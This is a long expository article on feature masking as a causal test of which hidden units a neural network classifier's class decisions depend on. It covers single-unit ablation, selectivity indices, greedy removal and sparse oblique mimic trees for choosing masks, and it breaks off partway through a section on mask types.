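# Feature masking as a test of which neural network features a class decision depends on

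## What the test does and what it needs

Feature masking tests which of a trained neural network's internal quantities a particular decision depends on. It applies to classifiers, which are networks that assign an input, such as a photograph or sound clip, to one of a fixed list of classes. An experimenter overwrites a few of the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer, runs the network again on the same inputs, and compares the two sets of answers class by class. If the network now fails on photographs of ski resorts but does as well as before on everything else, only its decisions about ski resorts depend on the overwritten numbers.

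The logic comes from lesion studies in neuroscience. Bell and Bultitude explain in *Methods matter* (2018) that observing a brain region's activity rise and fall with a behaviour shows only a correlation, and that researchers must interfere with the region to show causation. The standard evidence is a dissociation, in which damage to a region impairs one function and spares another. The evidence is stronger when damage to a different region does the reverse. Researchers now make the same comparison in large language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues overwrote the neurons most important to one task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

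### Cutting the network in two

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, by way of weights, the adjustable numbers that training has settled. Choose any layer, and the network falls into two functions. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, write the classifier f as

f(x) = g(F(x)).

Here x is the input, F is the network up to and including the chosen layer, and g is the rest. F turns x into a list of hidden features, z = F(x). A hidden feature, also called a unit, is one number that the network computes at that layer, such as the output of one neuron. From z, g computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The split between F and g does not come from training. Hada and colleagues call it an operational definition and point out that some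 architectures blur it, but it is exact whenever g uses only the chosen layer's output.

Studies count features differently, so their counts are not directly comparable. Many image classifiers are convolutional, which means that a layer applies each of its filters at many positions in the image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, treat a filter's whole output as one unit, so switching off one unit overwrites many numbers. Hada and colleagues count each number as a separate feature. Both groups worked on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. The first group counts 512 units there, and the second counts 8,192 features, 16 for each filter, one per position. An intervention on twenty units may therefore be similar in size to one on two hundred features.

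A mask, m, is a rule that overwrites chosen hidden features for every input and leaves the weights unchanged. The features it overwrites are the masked set, and the number that goes in place of each one is its replacement value. The masked network is

g(m(F(x))).

The simplest mask replaces the chosen features with zeros. Hada and colleagues use a more general form, m(z) = a ⊙ z + b, which multiplies each feature by one number and adds another (⊙ is element-by-element multiplication). Setting aᵢ to 0 replaces feature i with the constant bᵢ, while aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0 leave the feature unchanged. F and g stay the same, so any change in the predictions comes from the overwritten values. Retraining the network after the removal would instead test whether it could learn to classify without those features.

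### Why one accuracy figure is too coarse

Overall accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the network gets right, is a poor measure of the damage from masking because it barely changes when the damage is confined to one class. With 365 equally common classes, a network that misclassifies every input from one class loses at most 0.27 percentage points.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, then switched off a single unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, a change that could easily be mistaken for noise, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 200 test images per class, the network correctly classified about 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms,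 out of 73,000 test images in total.

A confusion matrix keeps this information. Its rows are the true classes (or the classes that the unmasked network predicted), its columns are the predicted classes, and its cells give the number or share of inputs. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The other cells show which classes the misclassified inputs were assigned to, which accuracy doesn't show even when it is computed for each class.

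The test is meant to detect class-specific dependence, which means that masking a set of features damages one class clearly more than it damages other classes, and more than masking comparable sets damages that class. Comparing classes rules out features that the whole network relies on. The comparison with other sets is needed because a fragile class would suffer from almost any damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that trained networks contain units that matter for most classes, units that matter only for particular classes, and units that do not matter at all. Off-target change is any damage to classes that the mask was not meant to affect.

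### The steps in order

1. Pick a layer, and with it the division into F and g.
2. Pick a small set of features at that layer, for example by ranking them one at a time or by reading a group off a small decision tree fitted to them.
3. Pick a replacement value for each feature in the set.
4. Run the same held-out inputs through the network with and without the mask. "Held-out" means that these inputs played no part in training the network or in choosing the set.
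5. Subtract the unmasked confusion matrix from the masked one. Each row of the difference sums to zero: a negative entry on the diagonal is what the class lost, and the positive entries in its row are where those inputs went.
6. Repeat the run with control masks, such as masks over randomly chosen features, and compare.

The test needs held-out inputs. Features chosen because removing them hurt performance on certain images will look more important on those images than on new ones. Bau and colleagues therefore ranked units on the training images, then measured the effect of removing them using a separate validation set.

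### A toy case

Take a network with four hidden features and three classes, bus, truck and boat, and let g compute these scores:

bus = 2z₁ + 2z₂; truck = 3; boat = 4z₃ + 4z₄.

The truck score is constant, so the predicted class is truck whenever neither of the other scores exceeds 3. Suppose every bus gives z = (1, 1, 0, 0), every truck gives (0, 1, 0, 0), every boat gives (0, 0, 1, 1), and the replacement value is zero.

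| Input | Features set to zero | z after the mask | Scores: bus, truck, boat | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | none | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4, 3, 0 | bus |
| truck | none | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 0 | truck |
| boat | none | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 3, 8 | boat |
| bus | z₁ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 0 | truck |
| bus | all except z₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 0 | truck |
| boat | z₃ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 3, 4 | boat |
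| boat | all except z₃ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 3, 4 | boat |

With z₁ set to zero, a bus has the same hidden features as a truck, so g cannot distinguish them. The mask does not change trucks and boats, because their z₁ is already zero. In a test with 100 inputs of each class, the difference between the two matrices is −100 in the cell for buses classified as buses, +100 in the cell for buses classified as trucks, and zero everywhere else.

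### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of features is necessary for a class decision if the decision fails when the experimenter masks the set. It is sufficient if the decision survives when the experimenter masks everything except the set. In the toy network, z₁ is necessary for "bus" but not sufficient, because the bus score passes 3 only when z₁ and z₂ are both present. z₃ is sufficient for "boat", because it raises the score to 4 alone, but it is not necessary, because z₄ does the same. An experimenter who masked only one feature at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that "boat" depends on no feature. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the "bus" arrangement as an AND gate and the "boat" arrangement as an OR gate, and warn that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

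Large networks show both patterns, and also cases where the two properties coincide. In their best-known example, Bau and colleagues took an existing VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 scene classes and tested it on telling ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would score 50% on this test. Removing the four most important of the 512 units lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%. Keeping only those twenty and zeroing the other 492 left it at 77.7%, so the twenty units were necessary for the decision and close to sufficient. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's own top twenty units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those twenty lowered it by an average of 3.6 points from the full network's accuracy.

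In the same experiment, removing the twenty ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes from 53.3% to 52.6%, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any effect. But if the classes are equally common, the complete loss of ski resorts could account for at most 0.27 points of that 0.7-point drop. Other classes must then have lost accuracy too, so the effect was not entirely specific to ski resorts. Only the full matrix would show which other classes were affected.

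*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) gives an example of neurons that are sufficient for a decision but mostly not necessary. It examines how the language model BERT separates human prose from the output of six text generators. The selected neurons, which numbered between 53 and 92, formed one sufficient set among others. Replacing them with their average values lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 points for random sets. The loss was clearly above the random baseline only for the generator Cohere, at 1.06 points.

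If masking a set of features breaks a decision, masking a larger set that contains it usually does too, so the masked set has to be small. Masking z₁ and z₃ together breaks "bus" just as masking z₁ does, even though the decision doesn't depend on z₃. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried every subset of groups of twelve neurons in small language models and found that overwriting a few of the twelve was often enough to flip the answer. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) reports an exception in a small network evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders, where disabling a second element sometimes restored the performance that disabling the first had disrupted.

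Sufficiency tests can also mislead when the network has a default class. Zeroing all four features of the toy network makes it classify every input as a truck, so the truck row of the matrix stays perfect even though no features remain. The two-way ski-resort test avoids this because a network that labeled every picture a ski resort would score only 50%.

Some researchers would reject the word "necessary" here. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reserve it for the claim that a particular input would have received a different answer without these features, and they argue that such a claim requires a model of what stays fixed when the features change. This objection is much weaker for a classifier with fixed weights, because the experimenter can run the same input with and without the features. But "without these features" still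 has no single meaning, since the experimenter can replace them with zero, an average or a value from another input. A finding of necessity therefore holds for a stated replacement value, and it does not show that the masked set is the only one the decision needs.

### Activity and pixels

Two other kinds of measurement are easy to confuse with this test. The first records what a feature responds to. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) distinguish this from how much the computation relies on the feature, and the toy network shows why. Every truck activates z₂, yet zeroing z₂ changes no truck's prediction. The feature z₃ is perfectly class-selective, since it is active only for boats, but zeroing it changes no boat's prediction.

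In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) selected neurons in an audio model by activity alone and then zeroed them. In a test of emotional speech, zeroing 22 neurons that respond to both anger and happiness lowered accuracy on those two emotions and barely changed it on the rest. In a test of musical genres, they zeroed 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz, and the change they report is an improvement on country and pop. Activity predicted the effect of zeroing fairly well in the first test but poorly in the second, which they could learn only by zeroing the neurons.

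In pixel masking, an experimenter greys out part of a photograph and checks whether the prediction changes, or computes a saliency map, an image that marks the regions with the most influence on the prediction. This is feature masking with the cut placed before the first layer, so F leaves its input unchanged and z is the photograph itself. The same pixel may show snow in one picture and sky in the next, so the experimenter needs a new mask for each picture, whereas one feature mask works for the whole test set. Bau and colleagues describe the difference as *where* versus *what*. A saliency map locates the part of the picture that mattered, while removing units identifies the visual patterns whose detection mattered. If a saliency map highlights the slopes of a ski resort, the experimenter can't tell from it whether twenty units carry that information or all 512 do.

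## Ranking single features by the damage their removal does to each class

The simplest way to find candidates for a mask is to remove features one at a time and see which classes suffer. An experimenter sets one unit to zero, runs the held-out inputs through the network, records the accuracy on every class, restores the unit and moves on to the next. If A(k) is the intact network's accuracy on class k, and Aᵢ(k) is its accuracy with unit i at zero, the damage to that class is

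dᵢ(k) = A(k) − Aᵢ(k).

In a network with 365 classes, each unit gets a vector of 365 such drops. To find candidates for "ski resort", the experimenter sorts the units by their ski-resort entry. Removing each unit once gives the drops for all classes, and only g has to run again for each removal, because the output of F stays the same.

### What single removals cost

Zhou and colleagues applied this procedure to AlexNet and to ResNet18, a newer convolutional network. They trained both on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and on Places, which has 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They measured the drops in accuracy on validation images, 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places. A single photograph can therefore change a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points in ImageNet and half a point in Places, so small drops in the list mean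 little.

They summarised each unit's list by its largest entry, the max class accuracy drop. The average of the entries is the drop in overall accuracy, since the classes are equally common. The two numbers can differ widely. Removing the bed unit described earlier barely changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mainly lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

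Such units are common. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, yet no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. This share is probably somewhat overestimated, because the largest of 365 noisy drops tends to overstate the true damage, but a 50-point drop on 200 images is far too large to be noise.

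### The selectivity index

Before removing anything, an experimenter could try to guess which units matter from their activity. The usual measure is class selectivity, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. For unit i and class k it is

selectivity = (mean activity for class k − mean activity for the rest) / (mean activity for class k + mean activity for the rest).

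For a convolutional unit, the experimenter first averages the activity over all positions in the image. Most studies then keep only the highest value over all classes. It runs from 0, for a unit that is equally active on average for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for one class only. (This assumes that activity is never negative, which holds in these networks because they replace negative outputs with zero.)

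A unit with a mean activity of 3 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit with means of 0.03 and 0.01 has the same selectivity, because the index is a ratio and doesn't depend on how strong the activity is overall. Morcos and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that a unit that carries a little information about many classes scores low.

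In the toy network with buses, trucks and boats, the selectivity index is a poor guide to which features the classes depend on. The feature z₃ gets the highest possible score, 1, although no boat depends on it. The feature z₂ has a selectivity of only 1/3 because it is equally active for buses and trucks, but removing it turns every bus into a truck.

### Overall accuracy against accuracy by class

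Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others in real networks. They zeroed each unit in turn and recorded the increase in test loss, which measures error over all classes together. They then computed the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase, which is 1 if the two put the units in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, and removing many highly selective units did almost no damage. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network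 trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even harm a network, and that trying to understand networks by studying such units "may be misleading".

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting non-selective units lowered it. The networks performed best with both kinds of unit, so the researchers did not conclude that selective units are useless.

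Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on AlexNet and confirmed that removing less selective units lowered overall accuracy more. But when they measured the largest drop in accuracy for any one class, this drop was greater when they removed more selective units.

Both results can hold because the two measures rank different units highly. A unit that only one of 365 classes depends on barely affects overall accuracy. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on every class by one point, overall accuracy also falls by one point, so that unit ranks higher even though no class depends on it much. Ranking units by overall accuracy therefore places specialised units near the bottom, even when one class depends on them heavily.

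This explains the ImageNet result better than it explains the other two. With ten classes, removing a unit that one class depended on entirely would lower overall accuracy by about 10 points, which would be easy to see. The selective units in the digit network whose removal did almost no damage must have been dispensable for some other reason, such as redundancy with other units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many units together.

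A unit's selectivity also gives some indication of which class its removal will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points. They used the units of three copies to fit a simple classifier that predicted the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for every class. The classifier was right for 38.1% of the units in the other two copies, compared with 0.27% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

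### Removing units greedily

The single-unit list has an obvious weakness as a way of choosing a group. The ten units that do the most damage alone are not necessarily the ten that do the most damage together, because some may duplicate each other's work. Zhou and colleagues therefore also built up groups by greedy removal, which works as follows:

1. Choose one class and start with the intact network.
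2. Zero each unit in the layer in turn, and record the accuracy on that class.
3. Keep the most damaging unit at zero for the rest of the procedure.
4. Test each of the remaining units again, now with the first one missing, and remove the most damaging.
5. Repeat until the group has the intended size.

They ran this separately for each Places class on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. On average, a class lost about 28 points of accuracy after 5 removals and more than 40 after 10. Individual classes fell to very low accuracy after 10 to 15 removals. Class accuracy hardly changed when they removed units in a random order, so the damage came from which units were removed, not how many.

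The figures of 28 and 40 points may be somewhat too high. Zhou and colleagues describe one validation set per collection and no separate images for choosing the units, so they may have chosen units and measured losses on the same images, which would inflate the figures. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing units on separate images, and still found large losses.

Greedy removal also takes many more runs of g than a single ranking. In a layer of 256 units, removing each unit on its own takes 256 runs and covers all classes. Building a group of ten greedily takes 256 + 255 + … + 247 = 2,515 runs, and the experimenter must start again for each class.

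The procedure can still miss a group of features because it evaluates only the next removal. In the toy network, removing either z₃ or z₄ alone causes no boats to be misclassified, so the first step provides no basis for choosing them over z₁ or z₂. The procedure can detect the importance of one only if the other happens to have been removed already.

### How training spreads the damage

The damage from removing a single feature also depends on how the network was trained. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so the network learns to work without any particular one. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread within every batch of training images.

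Zhou and colleagues added dropout and batch normalisation separately to AlexNet and again removed units one at a time. With dropout of half the units in the last convolutional layer, the largest drop in any one class's accuracy became much smaller for every unit in that layer, and larger for units in the layer before it. Dropout also lowered the network's overall accuracy by 2%. Batch normalisation left overall accuracy about the same and reduced the class accuracy drops in all the convolutional layers.

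Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout may give a network only limited protection against the removal of units. A network can withstand dropout by copying the same information into several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. They tested this by training networks on digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate, and then deteriorated quickly. Networks trained on the correct labels held up much better beyond that point. Batch normalisation, by contrast, lowered the selectivity of individual units and made the networks more robust to the removal of many units.

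In a network trained with dropout, finding only small drops when single units are removed doesn't show that the class decision is spread over the whole layer. The class may still depend on a small group of units in which the remaining members compensate when one is removed.

### Classes that improve

Some classes do better when a feature is removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* gives examples from a digit classifier with 94.6% accuracy and only 20 units in its first hidden layer.

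| Unit removed | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | −25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 19 | −11.6 | 1 loses far more than any other digit |
| 6 | −1.4 | no large effect |

Removing unit 12 lowers overall accuracy the most, but unit 19 is the better candidate for a class-specific mask because removing it mainly lowers accuracy on one digit. These drops are much larger than those in AlexNet, partly because this layer has only 20 units.

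The gain for digit 5 may arise because the network predicts whichever class has the highest score. Removing a unit that supports another digit can lower that digit's score, so some 5s that the intact network mistook for it may now be classified correctly. The study suggests that the network had come to misclassify a few digits as a result of training to classify many others correctly. It also found that some ImageNet classes improved when 10% or 25% of a layer's filters were removed from VGG-19, a much larger network. Such gains cancel losses in the average, which is another reason to keep the whole list of drops.

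In a sequel, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) replaced mean activity in the selectivity formula with change in accuracy, so that a unit scores high if its removal affects one class much more than the rest. They computed both versions for every unit in three small networks, trained on digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. The units with the most selective activity formed different clusters from the units whose removal had the most selective effects, and Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure describes a unit's role. They compared coloured maps by eye, so their evidence does not show how weak the relationship is.

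The formula also suits damage less well than activity, because a change in accuracy can be negative while mean activity cannot. If one class loses 10 points and the others gain 8 on average, the index is (10 + 8)/(10 − 8) = 9, which is meaningless on a scale that should end at 1. The plain list of drops avoids this problem.

### Training selectivity up or down

All the experiments so far remove units from a trained network. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that this cannot show whether a network needs selective units at all, because the network was trained with those units present. They instead added the average selectivity of all units to the training loss, with a weight that could either discourage or encourage selectivity.

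Discouraging selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at the strongest setting. The researchers also checked that selectivity had not simply shifted from single units to combinations of units.

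This is strong evidence that a network can classify well without very selective units, but a network that has such units may still depend on them. The masking test checks for that dependence in the finished network. Leavitt and Morcos also measured accuracy over all classes, so their results don't show which classes gained or lost.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They followed ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, through 90 training passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

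When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity in the early and middle parts from the start of training, the network ended up clearly less accurate, but when they began after one to five passes, it did almost as well as an untouched network. They therefore regard the selective units that remain in these parts as leftovers from early training.

Their results from removing units in the trained network fit this account. In the early and middle parts, removing the most selective units first reduced overall accuracy less than removing units at random, but in the last part it reduced accuracy more. An experimenter using selectivity as a guide should therefore look near the end of the network, where selective units are more likely to affect the output.

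### Strong activity and weak activity

Selectivity predicts damage better when combined with activity strength. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Much Easier Said Than Done* on AlexNet, VGG-16 and two newer networks. For each class, they sorted a layer's units into a four-by-four grid by selectivity (how much more active a unit was for that class than for others) and overall activity, with the same number of units in every cell. They zeroed one cell at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

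Removing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage in all four networks, though other cells also mattered in the two newer ones. The damage varied greatly between classes. Removing this cell from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, whereas for "junco", a small bird, no single cell's removal in any layer lowered it by more than 60.

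Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the class from the activity of each cell's units alone. Researchers often use probes to find where a network holds information about a class. The probes did well on selective cells, including those whose units were *less* active for the target class than for others. Removing these less active units had no effect on recognising the class, so the network's decision did not depend on the class information they held.

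One likely reason strength matters is that setting a unit to zero changes its output by exactly the amount of its activity. Zeroing an almost silent unit therefore changes its output very little, even if the unit is perfectly selective.

Finding the classes that depend on a unit requires looking beyond the inputs that activate it most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) zeroed every channel of ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much each ImageNet validation image contributed to the total effect on accuracy and loss. On average, the 100 images out of 50,000 (0.2%) that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5% of its effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One channel in the last part of the network responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at its most activating images would not know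 to check the dog classes.

### Activity as a shortlist

No measure of activity can replace removal, because a unit's activity depends only on F, the part of the network before the cut, while the damage from removing it also depends on g. Suppose the boat score in the toy network were 4z₃ + 2z₄ instead of 4z₃ + 4z₄. Every feature would have the same activity and selectivity as before. But setting z₃ to zero would now reduce a boat's score to 2, below the constant truck score of 3, and the network would classify every boat as a truck.

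In real networks, too, removing a feature can damage unexpected classes. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network in which some units respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Removing the face units did the most damage to several dog breeds and to objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing the word units damaged padlocks and wallets, but also insects. The study identified the most affected classes on one set of images and measured their losses on another, so these results don't come from selecting and measuring classes on the same images. Sometimes the damaged classes match the feature more closely. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports a unit in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cat eyes, and removing it mostly damages the cat classes.

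Activity is still useful for deciding what to remove first, especially in a large network. The audio model that Kawamura and colleagues studied has 36,864 neurons, and testing each one separately would take as many runs. They instead selected neurons that were active for only a few classes and masked two small groups of them. They also masked random groups of the same size. These caused smaller losses scattered over the classes in the emotion test and had no effect in the music test. Selecting by activity therefore identified neurons that influenced the output in both tests, although in the music test their activity did not correctly indicate which classes masking would affect.

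## Selecting a group of features with a sparse decision tree

Ranking units one at a time or removing them greedily is slow in a large layer, and both methods can miss features that can substitute for each other. Trying every group is impossible, because the 8,192 features in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 give 2⁸¹⁹² possible groups, a number with 2,467 digits. There are about 7 × 10⁵⁹ groups of exactly 20 features. Building one group of 200 greedily would take about 1.6 million runs of g. Hada and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier proposal by Kuhn and Kacker to search for combinations of features that are present in one class and rare or absent in the others.

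Their own method trains a second classifier, a small decision tree called a mimic tree. It takes the hidden features z as input and learns to give the same answers as g, the part of the network after the cut. The tree is easier to read than g, so an experimenter can see which features each of its decisions uses, pick a group for each class, and mask that group in the network itself.

### Oblique trees

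A decision tree classifies an input by a series of two-way choices. At each decision node the input goes left or right, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class label. In an ordinary, axis-aligned tree, each node compares one feature with a threshold. In an oblique tree, each node uses a weighted sum of features:

go right if w·z + c ≥ 0, otherwise go left.

Here w holds one weight per feature, w·z is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, and c is a constant called the bias. The tree is sparse if most of the weights are zero. Each node then uses a limited group of features, and the sign of each weight shows which way that feature pushes the input.

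A tree with two decision nodes, neither of which uses z₄, perfectly mimics the toy network with buses, trucks and boats. The first node computes z₂ − z₃, which is −1 for boats and 1 for everything else, so boats go left to a leaf and the rest go right. The second computes z₁ − 0.5z₂, which is 0.5 for buses and −0.5 for trucks, so buses go right and trucks go left.

### Training the tree

Training looks for the weights, biases and leaf labels that minimise

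E = Σₙ L(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁.

The first sum runs over the training images. T(zₙ) is the tree's prediction for image n, yₙ is the true class, and L is the classification loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The second sum runs over the decision nodes, and the L1 norm ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights at node i. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. A larger λ strengthens the penalty and gives a tree that uses fewer features.

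Hada and colleagues train the tree on the true classes rather than on the network's predictions. This makes little difference, because their networks classify nearly all the training images correctly.

The usual way to train a neural network, by following the gradient of the loss, doesn't work for a tree. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves every image on the same side of the node, so the loss doesn't change at all. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali (2018), in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, introduced a method that improves some nodes while holding the others fixed. Tree alternating optimisation, or TAO, works as follows:

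1. Start with a complete tree of a chosen depth and random weights. Send every training image through it and record which images reach each node.
2. Begin at the deepest level. Two nodes on the same level never receive the same image, so the experimenter can improve each one separately.
3. At a leaf, set the label to the most common class among the images that reach it.
4. At a decision node, check for each image what the left branch and the right branch would predict. If only one of them would be correct, mark the image with that direction. If both would be correct or both wrong, ignore the image, because this node can't change the outcome.
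5. Fit a logistic regression, a standard two-class linear classifier, that predicts these directions from the hidden features, with the L1 penalty on its weights. Its weights and bias become those of the node.
6. Move up a level and repeat until the root is done, then return to the bottom. Stop when the objective hardly falls any more or after a set number of passes.
7. Delete branches that no image reaches, and replace any branch whose images all belong to one class with a leaf.

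If a photograph of a lion reaches a node whose left branch would label it "lion" and whose right branch would label it "tiger cat", step 4 marks the photograph "left". If both branches would label it "lion", the node's weights don't affect its label, and step 5 can use them for images whose labels do depend on the branch.

The penalty also shrinks the tree. If it pushes all the weights of a node to zero, that node sends every image the same way and becomes redundant.

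TAO finds only a local optimum, a tree that can't be improved by changing one set of nodes while the rest stay fixed, so a better tree may exist. Step 5 is also approximate, because finding the weights that give the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known. Hada and colleagues trained trees from five random starting points and got very similar results.

CART, the standard method since the 1980s, builds a tree from the top down. At each node it picks the split that separates the classes most cleanly, and it never revisits the choice. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali used CART to train an oblique tree on the pixels of handwritten digits, then trained it further with TAO. The test error fell from 11.03% to 5.66%, and the number of decision nodes fell from 410 to 230.

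### From a node to a mask

Once the tree exists, an experimenter can work out which features to zero so that every input goes the same way at a given node. The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that hidden features are never negative, which holds in both of the networks that Hada and colleagues tested. The second is that the node's bias is close to zero compared with its weights, which Hada and colleagues report holds very well in their trees. The score at the node is then a difference between two sums, neither of which can be negative:

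w·z = Σ₊ wᵢzᵢ − Σ₋ |wᵢ|zᵢ.

The first sum runs over the features with positive weights, and the second over those with negative weights. Zeroing every positively weighted feature removes the first sum, so the score can't be above zero and inputs go left. Zeroing the negatively weighted features instead sends inputs right. Neither step depends on the input, so the same mask works for every image.

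Take a node with w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.6, 0) and an input with z = (1.0, 0.4, 0.9, 2.0). The score is

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.9 + 0 × 2.0 = 0.46,

so the input goes right. With features 1 and 2 set to zero, only the third term remains. The score is −0.54, and the input goes left. Feature 4 has the highest activity of all, but its weight is zero, so the mask can do anything to it without affecting this node.

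The argument would fail if the third feature were also zero, because the masked score would be exactly 0 and the rule sends a score of 0 to the right. Hada and colleagues therefore add a small positive number to every feature with a negative weight. Adding 0.1 to feature 3 changes the score from 0 to −0.06, and the input goes left. They expect such ties to be rare, but the addition also moves other inputs further from the boundary. Because the network's boundaries differ somewhat from the tree's, this extra distance makes the network more likely to give the intended answer too.

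In the general form m(z) = a ⊙ z + b, a mask that sends inputs left has aᵢ = 0 for features with positive weights, and aᵢ = 1 with a small positive bᵢ for features with negative weights. The additive term makes the test harder to interpret because the mask raises some features as well as removing others, and either change could be responsible if a class fails. An experimenter can separate the two by running the mask again without the additive term.

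The assumption about biases also needs checking in each tree. In one sparse tree from a 2024 workshop paper by Hada and colleagues, 13 of the 15 decision nodes have zero bias, but the other two have biases of −1.07 and −0.61. A negative bias makes it easier to send inputs left, because the remaining positive terms must outweigh it to send them right.

### Three masks

A mask for a whole class combines the masks for one or more nodes. The experimenter zeroes every feature that must be zero for at least one of these nodes, and adds the small positive numbers at the end.

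"None to class k" is meant to stop the network from predicting class k without affecting other classes. For every leaf labelled k, the experimenter masks the decision node directly above it so that inputs take the other branch. In the toy tree, the bus leaf lies to the right of the second node, where z₁ is the only feature with a positive weight. "None to bus" therefore zeroes z₁, which makes the toy network classify every bus as a truck. The mask may still affect other classes, even in the tree, because a feature zeroed for one node may also have a weight at other nodes.

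"All class k₁ to class k₂" also predicts where the inputs will go. It works only if the two classes are sibling leaves (leaves that hang from the same decision node) and k₁ has no other leaf. The experimenter masks that node so that everything goes to k₂. This zeroes the same features as "none to class k₁", because an input kept out of one sibling goes to the other. The only difference is that the inputs must end up in k₂ for the test to succeed. Hada and colleagues tried this in both directions on airliners and warplanes, fire engines and school buses, and container ships and speedboats.

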